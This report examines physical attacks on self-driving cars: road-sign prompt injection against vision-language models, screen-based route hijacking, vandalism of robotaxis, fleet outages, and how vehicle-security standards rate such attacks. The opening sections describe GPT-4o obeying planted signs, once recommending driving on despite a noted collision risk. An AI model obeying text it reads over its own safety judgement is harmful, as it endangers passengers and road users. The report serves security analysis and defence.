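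The team tested the signs on DriveLM, a research framework that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about a street scene and then asks what the car should do. They digitally inserted the signs into still photographs of real streets, so no car was driving during the test. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen answer 81.8 percent of the time. On photographs that the team hadn't used to design the signs, the rate was 81.9 percent, compared with 2.1 percent without a sign.

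InternVL, a smaller model with downloadable weights, gave the attacker's answer for 51 percent of the new photographs. But it gave the same answer 33 percent of the time when no sign was present, so the attack raised the rate by only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to fool because it reads text better. If they are right, more capable models could be more vulnerable, at least until developers train them to ignore such signs.

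The team also printed signs and placed them in front of a small robot car, with another robot blocking its way. GPT-4o answered that the car should proceed in 88 percent of cases when the sign was on the other robot and 93 percent when the sign stood to one side, compared with 4 percent without a sign. The team calculated these rates from photographs taken by the robot's camera, so the rates don't measure how often the robot would have hit something. One answer included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still recommended it because the sign suggested it was safe.

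A driving system could ignore all text except standard road signs, but it would then also ignore a handwritten "road closed" sign or a road worker's board. Burbano and colleagues argue that the car must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation. A separate check that prevents the car from driving into a detected obstacle, whatever the language model outputs, should stop the most dangerous of these commands. It would be less effective against a sign that sends the car down a wrong but empty street.

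Signs like these may transfer between models more often than printed patterns do, because any model that reads English can read "proceed", while a computed pattern exploits the details of a particular network. This is a guess, because the team designed signs separately for each model and tested them on new photographs, but did not test whether a sign designed for one model also worked on the other.

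### Steering a car off its route

End-to-end driving models, which turn camera images directly into a planned path, may also give an attacker more continuous control. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) described patterns that made a simulated car take the wrong turn at a junction. Sun and colleagues extended the idea to whole routes with their screen on the back of a vehicle ahead. A rear-facing camera tracks how the victim responds, and the system changes the image whenever the victim drifts from the attacker's route. If one pattern has too little effect, the system can display a stronger one, which isn't possible with a sticker.

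The result of 34 hijacked routes out of 39 comes from the CARLA driving simulator and was the same for each of two driving models. The attack was less reliable on routes with more junctions. Counting both models, it succeeded on 25 of 26 routes with one junction and 20 of 26 with three. Heavy rain and low sun sometimes made the attack fail by blurring the screen or changing its colours.

The simulated cars were much easier targets than a robotaxi. They steered mainly by a front camera, and the attacker had full access to the driving model. They also drove poorly. On the attacker's routes, one model braked hard an average of 97 times without an attack and 44 times during one.

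Sun and colleagues tested the attack without access to the victim's model on only four routes. The victims ran two variants of the model used to design the images. One variant followed the attacker's whole route every time, while the other completed only 89 and 79 percent of two of the routes. These results provide little evidence of whether the attack would work on a company's private software, because both variants were closely related to the model used to design the images.

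The physical test used a miniature car indoors, with a phone as the attacker's screen. The car was programmed to go straight. In one of two test areas, it steered an average of 20 degrees left when the phone showed the "left" image and 13 degrees right when the phone showed the "right" one. This shows that an image on a real screen can influence steering, but the team didn't try to lead the miniature car to a destination.

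### Attackers who can practise on the car

The 6.67 percent success rate on commercial cars applies to an attacker who copies a published pattern onto a sign. Such a person would probably fail, and couldn't know in advance which car or sign might be vulnerable. Most pranksters are in this position, as is a criminal who doesn't know which model the victim will arrive in.

The rate is a much weaker guide to the risk from someone who can buy or rent the target car. Wang and colleagues needed a little over two hours per car to try 14 signs three times each. An attacker could do the same in private, check the dashboard display to see whether the car has detected each sign, and take only a working sign to the road. Two attacks on stop signs worked in every run on Car 2, and that matters more to someone who owns one than the failure of 28 other combinations.

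In the tests, designs worked on average one time in 15. If each new design had that chance of working on a particular car, independent of the others, an attacker who tried 30 would have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one that worked. The assumption of independence favors the attacker, since both successes were on the same car and the same sign, and some cars may resist every design of this kind. But the attacker can also learn from each failure and improve the next design, which the tests didn't allow because they used fixed, published patterns.

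Practicing an attack on a robotaxi is harder. Without a stolen car or an insider's help, an attacker would have to experiment on public roads, where the car's cameras record each attempt and the company can change the software afterwards. A state might manage this, but a missed sign would lead to a crash only if another vehicle were in the robotaxi's path and the robotaxi failed to detect it.

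## What attackers have done to vehicles on public roads

People who attack self-driving cars on public roads have so far used traffic cones, eggs, fire, and their own hands and feet. There appears to be no confirmed public case of a malicious attack on a car in traffic using a laser, a forged radar echo or a computed pattern. The record therefore supports a threat model of unskilled attackers who get close to a car and count on it to stop. It is much less informative about skilled attackers, because their attacks might be mistaken for ordinary faults.

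### Cones on bonnets

In July 2023, California regulators were about to vote on whether Waymo and its rival Cruise could carry paying passengers throughout San Francisco. Taylor (2023) reports in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* that Safe Street Rebel, an activist group opposed to the expansion, posted a video showing that a traffic cone on the bonnet disables a robotaxi. KQED describes two masked people running up to a driverless car and putting a cone on it. The car flashed its orange lights and stayed where it was.

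Mission Local followed the activists one night and saw them stop a Waymo and a Cruise in the middle of a street within 45 minutes. The activists said company staff could arrive in as little as ten minutes to free a car. Cuthbertson writes in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* that the software treats the cone as a construction hazard that the car can't pass. The attack took no technical skill to develop, and anyone who had seen the video could repeat it.

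### The Denver egg attacks

Waymo began carrying passengers in Denver in September 2026 and runs a little over 100 vehicles there. By late November, it had linked one man to about 30 attacks on its cars in the city, roughly one every two or three days.

According to a police account quoted by Attack of the Fanboy from a New York Times report, a man in Denver stopped his Toyota Corolla in front of Waymos, got out, placed orange cones around them so that they couldn't move, and threw eggs at them. Sometimes he threw the eggs from his own seat. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* adds that he occasionally left the cones behind, so a car could remain stuck after he left. One passenger who filmed an attack said he was "more shocked than scared" and doubted that the man had noticed him.

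Reports disagree about the cost. Attack of the Fanboy and Jalopnik put it at about $2,000 so far, while Cuthbertson gives $800 to $2,000 per vehicle, which would be $24,000 to $60,000 for 30 attacks. Waymo also had to take the cars out of service for cleaning. Even $60,000 is small for a company of Waymo's size, but the attacker paid only for some eggs and cones.

Waymo asked the police to pursue seven of the incidents. A deputy district attorney found that criminal charges were not appropriate and called it a civil matter. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," a spokesman for the office said. The reported explanation doesn't cover whether boxing in an occupied car could be an offence. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that the office later began collecting evidence of damage and that officials were still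 investigating on December 3.

We can only guess at the man's motive. His Corolla belonged to a fleet that leases cars to Lyft drivers, and Jalopnik suggests that robotaxis were costing him money, but the police have not released his name.

The case weakens the argument that a robotaxi's cameras will deter pranksters. Waymo's cars recorded the man and his vehicle, and he kept coming back. Cameras were more useful in San Francisco in 2024, when they helped the police catch a suspect, according to KQED's *Man charged in 17 Waymo tire slashings*. Slashing a tyre does more obvious damage than throwing an egg, which washes off, so footage may deter people only from acts that prosecutors are willing to charge.

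### Damaged sensors and burnt cars

Some attackers have targeted the sensors with crude methods. SVDaily's *Man Charged With Vandalizing Waymo Vehicles* (2025) reports that a San Francisco man was charged after he allegedly dived onto a Waymo's bonnet on July 4, 2025, and put a cone over its sensor dome. Later that month he allegedly damaged another car's top sensor. Prosecutors accuse him of caving in a windscreen in August while a passenger was in the car. In 2024, another man in the city effectively disabled a stopped robotaxi with passengers inside by trying to cover its sensors.

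These attempts to blind a car by hand are probably the closest match in the public record to the laboratory attacks on sensors. They work best on a car that has already stopped.

Arson has destroyed whole vehicles. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco surrounded an empty Waymo, and somebody threw a firework into it. Fortune (2024) could not establish whether the crowd was hostile to robotaxis or a celebration had got out of hand. On June 8, 2025, protesters in Los Angeles burned at least five Waymos, according to Scientific American's *Thermal Runaway Explains Why Waymo Cars Burned So Completely* (2025). Once the battery packs caught fire, temperatures passed 1,000 degrees Celsius and the cars gave off hydrogen fluoride, a toxic gas. Fortune (2025) reports that the fires harmed no riders or Waymo employees, but police warned the public to stay away because of the fumes.

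### Passengers trapped by attackers

In the most frightening incidents, attackers exploit the yielding rule while someone is in the car. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo, tried to lift it, and shouted that he wanted to kill the three passengers for giving money to a robot. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, says that the passengers called Waymo, whose staff refused to direct the car away while someone stood nearby. The attack lasted about six minutes, until bystanders cheering the man on distracted him and he moved far enough away for the car to leave.

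On May 9, two men attacked another Waymo in the same city. The AI Incident Database records that one of them grabbed the bumper and the car did not move. Remote staff declined the passenger's request to move it while the men smashed the windows and climbed on top. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, says the attack lasted about ten minutes and the passenger couldn't sound the horn. The passenger reported a possible cut from the glass and said he had expected to die.

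One passenger in this position saw risks in having a human driver. When five men on e-bikes surrounded the Waymo he was riding in in Los Angeles and demanded that he open up, he stayed inside with the doors locked until they left about five minutes later. He told The New York Times that a driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. But the attack in May shows that locked doors protect a passenger only until an attacker breaks the windows, and a car that won't move gives the attacker time to do that.

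Waymo called the January attack rare. The company carried passengers on 15 million trips in 2025, so even 15 such attacks that year would have been one per million trips. No published count of these attacks is available to check Waymo's claim.

### Booking cars to clog a street

In July 2025, 50 people went to a dead-end street in San Francisco at dusk and each ordered a Waymo at the same time. The organiser, Riley Walz, announced it in October as a "Waymo DDoS", after the computer attack that floods a server with requests. Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street*, writes that Waymo disabled rides until the next morning because of the pile-up. But Walz, quoted in SFist's *50 Waymos sent to dead end SF street in pranksters DDOS attack* (2025), said Waymo stopped rides only within two blocks.

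Nobody got into the cars. The Independent quotes Walz as saying that the cars left after about ten minutes and charged a $5 no-show fee, or $250 in all if everyone paid. The prank is a borderline case of a physical attack, since the participants used the app as any customer would and did nothing to the cars or their sensors. A company can counter it fairly easily by limiting how many cars it sends to one street. But the prank shows that people can bring many robotaxis to a place they choose without any equipment.

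### Whether anyone spoofs sensors outside the laboratory

No spoofing attack in traffic has been confirmed, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, because it rests mostly on the absence of news reports. The reports that do exist describe research rather than criminal attacks. For example, a University of California announcement about the study of nine commercial LiDARs warns that lasers could cause unsafe braking or collisions.

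Interference with satellite signals has affected ordinary road users. In 2013, the US Federal Communications Commission proposed fining a New Jersey truck driver almost $32,000 for using a GPS jammer to hide his movements from his employer. The jammer had interfered with a system that guides aircraft at Newark airport. In Israel in 2024, false GPS signals meant to misdirect missiles and drones also made drivers' phones show their location as Beirut.

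Neither case involved a self-driving car or an attempt to mislead a driver. A robotaxi that matches its surroundings to a detailed map should cope better than a phone, although its passengers' phones might still send it to the wrong pickup point. The two cases show that sensor attacks spread beyond laboratories when somebody has an ordinary reason to carry them out, such as hiding from an employer. Few people have a comparable reason to stop a LiDAR from detecting a pedestrian.

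### What happens when many cars stop at once

None of the deliberate attacks stopped more than a few dozen cars at a time. Two failures that no attacker caused give a better idea of the harm a larger denial of service could do.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote operator before they go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests that operators fell behind. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer.

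The best figures come from a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Waymo (2026) counted 829 of its vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people retrieved the others by hand. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives at least 63 retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's figures. SFCTA also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which can't be right if only 829 were there. It probably confused stops with cars. Waymo's count of stops includes some with ordinary causes, such as congestion, so it overstates the effect of the dark traffic lights.

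Waymo vehicles caused traffic jams and, according to SFCTA, also delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them at the substation. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire. Waymo suspended its service about ten minutes later.

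CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, which differs from Waymo's explanation. Both causes may have contributed. Either way, the weak point was the cars' dependence on the about 70 remote staff on duty for the whole fleet.

A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose 70 operators take a minute over each request (an invented figure), and so clear 70 a minute. At 60 requests a minute, they keep up and the typical wait is almost nothing. If demand rises by two thirds, to 100 a minute, the backlog grows by 30 every minute. After ten minutes, a new request has to wait more than four minutes, which is long enough to block a junction.

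Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. These changes should help in the next blackout, but they didn't prevent other mass stoppages. On July 4, 2026, cars stalled among the crowds leaving San Francisco's fireworks. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that some took three to four hours to remove because tow trucks were stuck in the same traffic.

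The Wuhan outage was more dangerous for passengers because some cars stopped in moving traffic. Around 9 p.m. on March 31, 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu halted across the city. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that the police counted more than 100 and blamed a "system malfunction". Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports that some people were stuck for nearly two hours.

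The police reported no injuries. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), written 100 days later, says that several drivers ran into the back of stopped cars. It also says the cars stopped where they were because losing contact with Baidu's cloud servers triggered their minimal risk condition. That explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Baidu had still not published a cause by September.

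After the outage, Baidu's cars stayed off Wuhan's roads for about four months and then returned only to outlying districts. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China also suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months. An attacker who wants to hurt a company or an industry could therefore do more damage by stopping cars for one night than by throwing eggs at them for years.

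Neither outage proves that a physical attacker could do the same. One began with a power failure and the other apparently with a lost connection, and someone with a laser at the roadside can cause neither. A saboteur might cause a similar outage by cutting the power to a district, without touching a car. The outages mainly show how much damage cars can do when many of them stop in bad places.

### Why the record is incomplete

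Police and court records miss most minor attacks. In Denver, Waymo's investigators counted about 30 incidents but reported seven to the police.

Companies hold most of the remaining evidence. Waymo refused to give the passenger in the May attack the car's video of it. Barmann adds that the police couldn't seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo wanted to press charges. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the company declined to tell regulators how many cars had stalled in the blackout. Three weeks later it disclosed how many cars had been in the area and how many long stops they had made, but not how many had stalled. It also said it still claimed the right to keep such data confidential in its regular reports.

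A successful spoofing attack might also look like a malfunction. Phoenix New Times' *Angry Residents, Abrupt Stops* describes a Waymo minivan that braked for no apparent reason on a clear road in Chandler, Arizona, in October 2020. The backup driver saw a message recommending a stop, and a pickup behind clipped the van as it swerved. Nothing suggests an attack, but if someone had made the van's sensors detect a phantom obstacle, the police report might have read much the same. Only the raw sensor data could have revealed the cause.

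Fleets were also small until recently, which limits what we can conclude from the absence of attacks. If something has not happened in *N* miles, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on its rate, with 95 percent confidence, at about 3/*N* per mile. Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles, so a rate of one spoofing attack per 90 million miles would be consistent with none so far. The fleet now drives 4 million miles a week, according to Stumpf, so that rate would mean an attack about every five months. This calculation assumes that attacks happen at random and that someone would have recognised and reported every one. Neither is likely with a careful attacker, so the real upper limit is higher.

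States are the hardest attackers to judge from past incidents, because two different explanations fit the public record. A state may have no interest in robotaxis, particularly if the people it wants to harm travel with human drivers. Or it may be saving a method that works, because using it would give the manufacturer recordings to study and a reason to fix the weakness.

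## How standards and regulators rate physical attacks

Carmakers have to choose which attacks to defend against without a complete record of real ones. Their usual method comes from ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 vehicle cybersecurity standard. The method rates an attack by the harm it would do and the effort it would take, so attacks that need more resources get lower ratings. This is a problem for anyone worried about attacks by states, which can supply those resources.

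### The risk assessment step by step

The standard's threat analysis and risk assessment has eight main steps. Suppose a carmaker applies them to a self-driving car approaching a stop sign.

1. **Identify the assets.** An asset is anything whose loss or corruption could cause harm. Here it is the car's recognition of stop signs.
2. **Describe the damage scenarios.** The car crosses the junction without stopping, and a lorry hits it.
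3. **Describe the threat scenarios.** An attacker makes the car's software miss or misread the sign.
4. **Rate the impact.** Analysts rate safety, financial, operational and privacy harm separately, as severe, major, moderate or negligible. A fatal crash is severe.
5. **Work out the attack paths.** A path is a series of actions that brings about the threat. An attacker might design a pattern, test it on a rented car and stick it on the sign at night. Pulling the sign down is another path.
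6. **Rate the feasibility of each path.** The ratings are high, medium, low and very low.
7. **Determine the risk value.** This combines impact and feasibility in a number from 1 (lowest) to 5.
8. **Decide how to treat the risk.** The carmaker can avoid it by keeping the car away from such junctions, reduce it by storing stop lines in the map, share it with an insurer or supplier, or retain it, which means accepting it and recording why.

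Companies can choose their own way of combining the two ratings. The standard includes this example:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The impact ratings leave out some of the harm that attackers of robotaxis have done or might want to do. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025) point out in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* that financial impact in the standard means losses to road users, not to the company. A carmaker can add categories, but the basic four don't count lost fares or a fleet's suspension. The safety rating also depends on how badly a person could be hurt, not on how many people could be hurt. An attack that could kill one passenger and one that could kill passengers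 across a fleet are both rated severe.

### How the attack-potential method scores effort

To rate feasibility, analysts can score an attack's potential on five factors and add up the points. The scale adapts one from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Röttgermann and colleagues reproduce the values that ISO/SAE 21434 uses:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a week 0, a month 1, six months 4, three years 10, longer 19 |
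| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The window of opportunity is how much access an attacker has to the target, and for how long. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that elapsed time includes finding the weakness as well as exploiting it. A sticker that takes a minute to put up may therefore still score points for months of design work.

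The standard recommends this method but doesn't require it. One alternative uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used scale for software flaws. Another is based only on how close the attacker has to get. It rates attacks over a network as the most feasible and attacks that need physical access as the least. That makes sense for computer intrusions, because someone on the internet can reach far more cars than someone who needs physical access. But it gives absurd results for physical attacks, since smashing a sensor with a hammer would be rated among the least feasible attacks on a car.

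### Three attacks on one scale

The scores below are illustrative, not official. They assume each attack works and the attacker starts from scratch. The sticker attack targets a car model that the attacker can rent and test. The LiDAR attack hides a pedestrian from a car travelling at 60 km/h.

| Factor | Removing a stop sign | Crafted sticker | LiDAR spoofing of a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 4 | 4 |
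| Expertise | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| **Total** | **1** | **15** | **23** |
| **Feasibility** | **High** | **Medium** | **Low** |
| **Risk value if the impact is severe** | **5** | **4** | **3** |

Removing the sign takes ordinary tools and a few minutes when nobody is watching. The sticker attack needs an expert and a test car, which counts here as specialised equipment. Marchiori and colleagues add that the attacker has to know which road the target will take, and a less predictable target would raise the score for the window of opportunity. The LiDAR attack needs several kinds of expertise, purpose-built equipment and a clear view of the sensor for several seconds. The parts for the published version were fairly cheap, but the scale measures how hard equipment is to obtain or build, not just its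 price.

Small changes in judgement can move an attack into another band. If an analyst decides that one expert could carry out the LiDAR attack with specialised equipment, its total falls to 18, in the medium band. If another analyst considers the window of opportunity difficult, the total rises to 29, in the very low band. Röttgermann and colleagues expect experts to disagree like this and note that a points system can't remove the uncertainty.

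The rating also depends on the scoring system. The same team compared attack potential with HEAVENS, an older vehicle-security method that ignores elapsed time and weights the other four factors equally. They estimated the missing time score from the other factors and matched up the two sets of bands. The methods gave the same rating for 189 of the 256 possible combinations of scores and differed by one band for the rest. The agreement is fairly good, but the team had chosen the conversion to bring the two methods close together.

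Secrecy can change a score more than the attacker's skill does. If the sticker works only when the attacker has confidential details of the car's software, the attack's total rises from 15 to 22. If those details are strictly confidential, the total rises to 26, and the feasibility drops from medium to very low. A carmaker can therefore lower the risk value on paper by keeping its software secret, even though the software is no harder to fool and one leak would undo the reduction.

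Publishing an attack has a similar effect. Once somebody posts a working sticker design online, a layman with a printer can use it, so the score falls from 15 to 1, the same as for removing the sign. A carmaker that never updated its assessment would still rate the sticker as medium.

### Why the method discounts well-resourced attackers

Each extra expert, month of work or custom-built device adds points, and more points mean lower feasibility. The method therefore gives low feasibility ratings to attacks that only a well-resourced attacker can carry out. An attack that scores 23 is rated low even though a state might have no trouble with it. All scores above 25 get the same rating, although the maximum is 57 and an attack that scores 26 may be well within a state's reach.

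A good argument for this choice is that far more people can carry out an easy attack than a hard one. As an invented example, suppose a million people in a city could remove a stop sign and one in 100,000 would do it to cause a crash, which makes ten attackers. If ten organisations could spoof a moving car's LiDAR and one in ten would, that makes one attacker. Protecting passengers in general means dealing with the ten first, and a state that can spoof LiDAR could also remove a stop sign.

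Analysts can also judge the effort an attack takes better than they can guess a foreign government's plans. Difficulty lowers an attack's rating less than it might seem. An attack that needs an expert and bespoke equipment, but nothing else, scores 13 and still counts as highly feasible. In the example matrix, a severe impact keeps the risk value at 2 or more, however hard the attack is.

The average passenger's risk is a poor guide for someone a state wants to kill, because the state is the only attacker who matters to that person and the effort required doesn't deter it. The five factors used to rate attacks leave out motive and the risk of getting caught, though that risk may be why a state would choose a laser over removing a sign. A carmaker that sells to governments could consider both in its own assessment, but the scoring method doesn't call for this.

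ISO/IEC 18045 instead uses the points to show how capable an attacker must be, so that an evaluator can say which attackers a product withstands. An attack with 20 to 24 points requires an attacker with "high" potential. ISO/SAE 21434 converts the same range to "low" feasibility, so the need for a capable attacker becomes a reason to worry less about the attack.

*PSP Framework* (2023) also objects that the fixed weights can't be adjusted to suit vehicles and can give misleading results. One problem for physical attacks is that developing an attack and using it count equally. A LiDAR attack that takes six months to develop and a few seconds to repeat gets the same score for the tenth car as for the first.

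### A risk ranking from the University of California

*Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024) scores physical attacks by how likely someone is to use them in daily life. It reviews 56 papers from 2017 to 2023 on attacks against perception and sorts the attacks into eight types.

They identified seven factors that affect an attacker's choice: knowledge of the system, effectiveness, robustness to different conditions, ease of deployment, stealth, cost, and whether researchers had tested the attack on a component, in simulation or on a whole vehicle. Their first ranking uses only ease of deployment, stealth and cost. They give each a value of 1, 2/3 or 1/3, with higher values for easier, stealthier or cheaper attacks, and multiply the three values to get the risk score.

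| Attack type | Ease | Stealth | Cheapness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image, such as a picture of a pedestrian | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch or sticker | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage covering a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Projected light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
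| Laser or infrared light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Sound | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

Chakraborty and Chen recommend prioritising printed images, patches and camouflage. They rank a laser attack near the bottom because the equipment can cost about $10,000, is hard to carry and would be visible to people on the street. The laser also ranks below the sticker in the illustrative scores above, and under both methods, attacks that only well-funded attackers can manage rank lower.

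The scores are best read as a rough ranking. Chakraborty and Chen call them likelihoods, but printed images score 1, which would mean that someone was certain to use them. They say the values are subjective and that measuring them would take a user study. The order depends on individual judgements. If 3D printing were rated medium cost instead of high, specially shaped objects would rise from 0.33 to 0.67 and tie with patches.

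More importantly, the ranking leaves out whether an attack works, and patches rarely worked in the tests on commercial cars. If patches got the lowest value for effectiveness and shaped objects the highest, patches would fall to 0.22, below shaped objects at 0.33. Chakraborty and Chen plan to add the four missing factors. Even then, the ranking would cover only attacks that deceive perception, so it would omit the attacks people carry out most, such as putting a cone on the bonnet.

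### What UN Regulation 155 requires

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a UN Economic Commission for Europe rule that countries apply by treaty, requires carmakers in much of the world to assess cyber risks. It has covered all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle-security company VicOne.

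A carmaker must hold a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system. Before the authorities approve a type of vehicle for sale, the carmaker must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, add proportionate protection and test it. The vehicle must be able to detect and prevent attacks and provide data for investigating them. The carmaker must keep the assessment up to date and report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its defences still work. These duties should lead the carmaker to update an old score when a published sticker design makes it obsolete, provided that the carmaker considers stickers to be cyberattacks.

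Regulation 155 doesn't require the attack-potential method or set a minimum level of attacker that a car must withstand. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, says the regulation's requirements map closely to ISO 21434, so carmakers often use the standard to comply. The scores can then affect what the authorities check. They must test a sample of the carmaker's defences, mainly against the risks that the assessment rated as high. They are therefore less likely to independently test an attack that was rated as hard to carry out.

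The regulation includes a list of threats that every assessment must consider. Most concern software, networks and company servers. Three entries come close to physical attacks on sensors:

| Threat on the list | Listed countermeasure | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofed messages, including satellite-navigation messages | Check that messages are authentic and unaltered | Suits signed satellite signals, but not unsigned ones |
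| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | Could include lasers and radar jamming, but controlling access wouldn't stop them |
| Manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Measures against unauthorised access | The wording is broad, but the example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor |

The most useful advice for sensors is in a note about falsified driving data, such as mileage, where a carmaker looking for advice on LiDAR might miss it. The note suggests comparing data from different sources, which is the idea behind sensor fusion, but its wording is only "could".

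The list has no entry for altered signs, adversarial objects or other changes to the road scene. The regulation also defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to "electrical or electronic components", and putting a sticker on a sign doesn't touch any of these. But carmakers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so an authority could still insist that they include doctored signs.

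In 2018, Monteuuis and colleagues, several of whom worked for the carmaker Groupe PSA, offered a way to settle this. They classify altering a sign as an indirect attack on the car's sensors, with the sign as a secondary target. Removing the sign is then an indirect form of blinding. On that reading, both belong in a carmaker's assessment, because the effect on the sensor matters, not where the attacker stands.

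Regulators have revised how the list describes spoofing once. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) records that all 35 countries voting in June 2023 supported an amendment with better explanations and examples of spoofing threats. The current spoofing entries still cover only messages, such as those between vehicles, and not false echoes or images.

### Hazards without a fault

A car can also be dangerous when nothing in it has broken and nobody has attacked it. ISO 21448 covers these hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality". They arise when a triggering condition exposes a weakness in the design. For example, sign-recognition software that works poorly against a bright background may miss a stop sign when the sun sets behind it. Engineers look for such conditions, test the car in them and improve it until the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to search for dangerous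 situations that nobody has thought of, for instance through simulation and long test drives.

ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which means using the car in a way the manufacturer didn't intend but could have predicted, such as falling asleep while a driver-assistance system is steering. It excludes cybersecurity threats and doesn't count deliberate tampering with the system as misuse. It leaves attacks to security standards such as ISO/SAE 21434.

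Deliberate deception can fall between safety engineering and security engineering. Safety engineers have to consider a stop sign blown down by the wind. If someone pulls the sign down to cause a crash, the safety engineers can call it an attack and leave it to the security engineers, who can reply that nobody attacked an electronic component. The car receives the same signals in both cases. A person who blocks a robotaxi fits just as poorly, because that person isn't using the car or interfering with its electronics.

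Gilmer and colleagues argued that good safety work protects against some attacks. But an attacker can deliberately cause a failure that a safety engineer reasonably accepted because it was extremely rare.

Approval authorities can notice the gap because Regulation 155 requires them to have staff who understand vehicle risk assessment. A footnote gives both ISO/SAE 21434 and an earlier version of ISO 21448 as examples of what those staff should know.

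### The new rules on automated driving

On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries approved identical requirements in separate votes for two treaties, and that UN officials expect them to take effect in January 2027. Manufacturers will have to show that their systems pose "no unreasonable risk", monitor them in service, and store safety-relevant data.

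The new rules rely mainly on the existing ones to address attacks. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by AUTOCRYPT, another vehicle-security company, describes cybersecurity as a duty throughout the vehicle's life, consistent with Regulation 155. It mentions no separate test for spoofed sensors or doctored signs. The requirement to record data around safety-related events could help investigators tell an attack from a fault, but probably only if the records include raw sensor data.

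The general safety requirement might do more to address physical attacks. According to AUTOCRYPT, a self-driving car must be at least as safe as a competent human driver and prevent injuries that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A competent driver would still recognise a stop sign with a patterned sticker on it, so an authority could argue that a self-driving car should too, whether the sticker is vandalism or an attack. The argument is weaker for a laser aimed at a LiDAR sensor, because human drivers face no close equivalent.

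The European Union and Britain backed the new rules, and for now their main requirements on physical attacks are those of Regulation 155. China is preparing a mandatory national standard based on the global rules. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) says drafting was still under way in June, but 王's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026) reported on the same day that the standard was finished and awaiting approval. Both reports describe measures against misuse by the car's users but don't mention attackers at the roadside.

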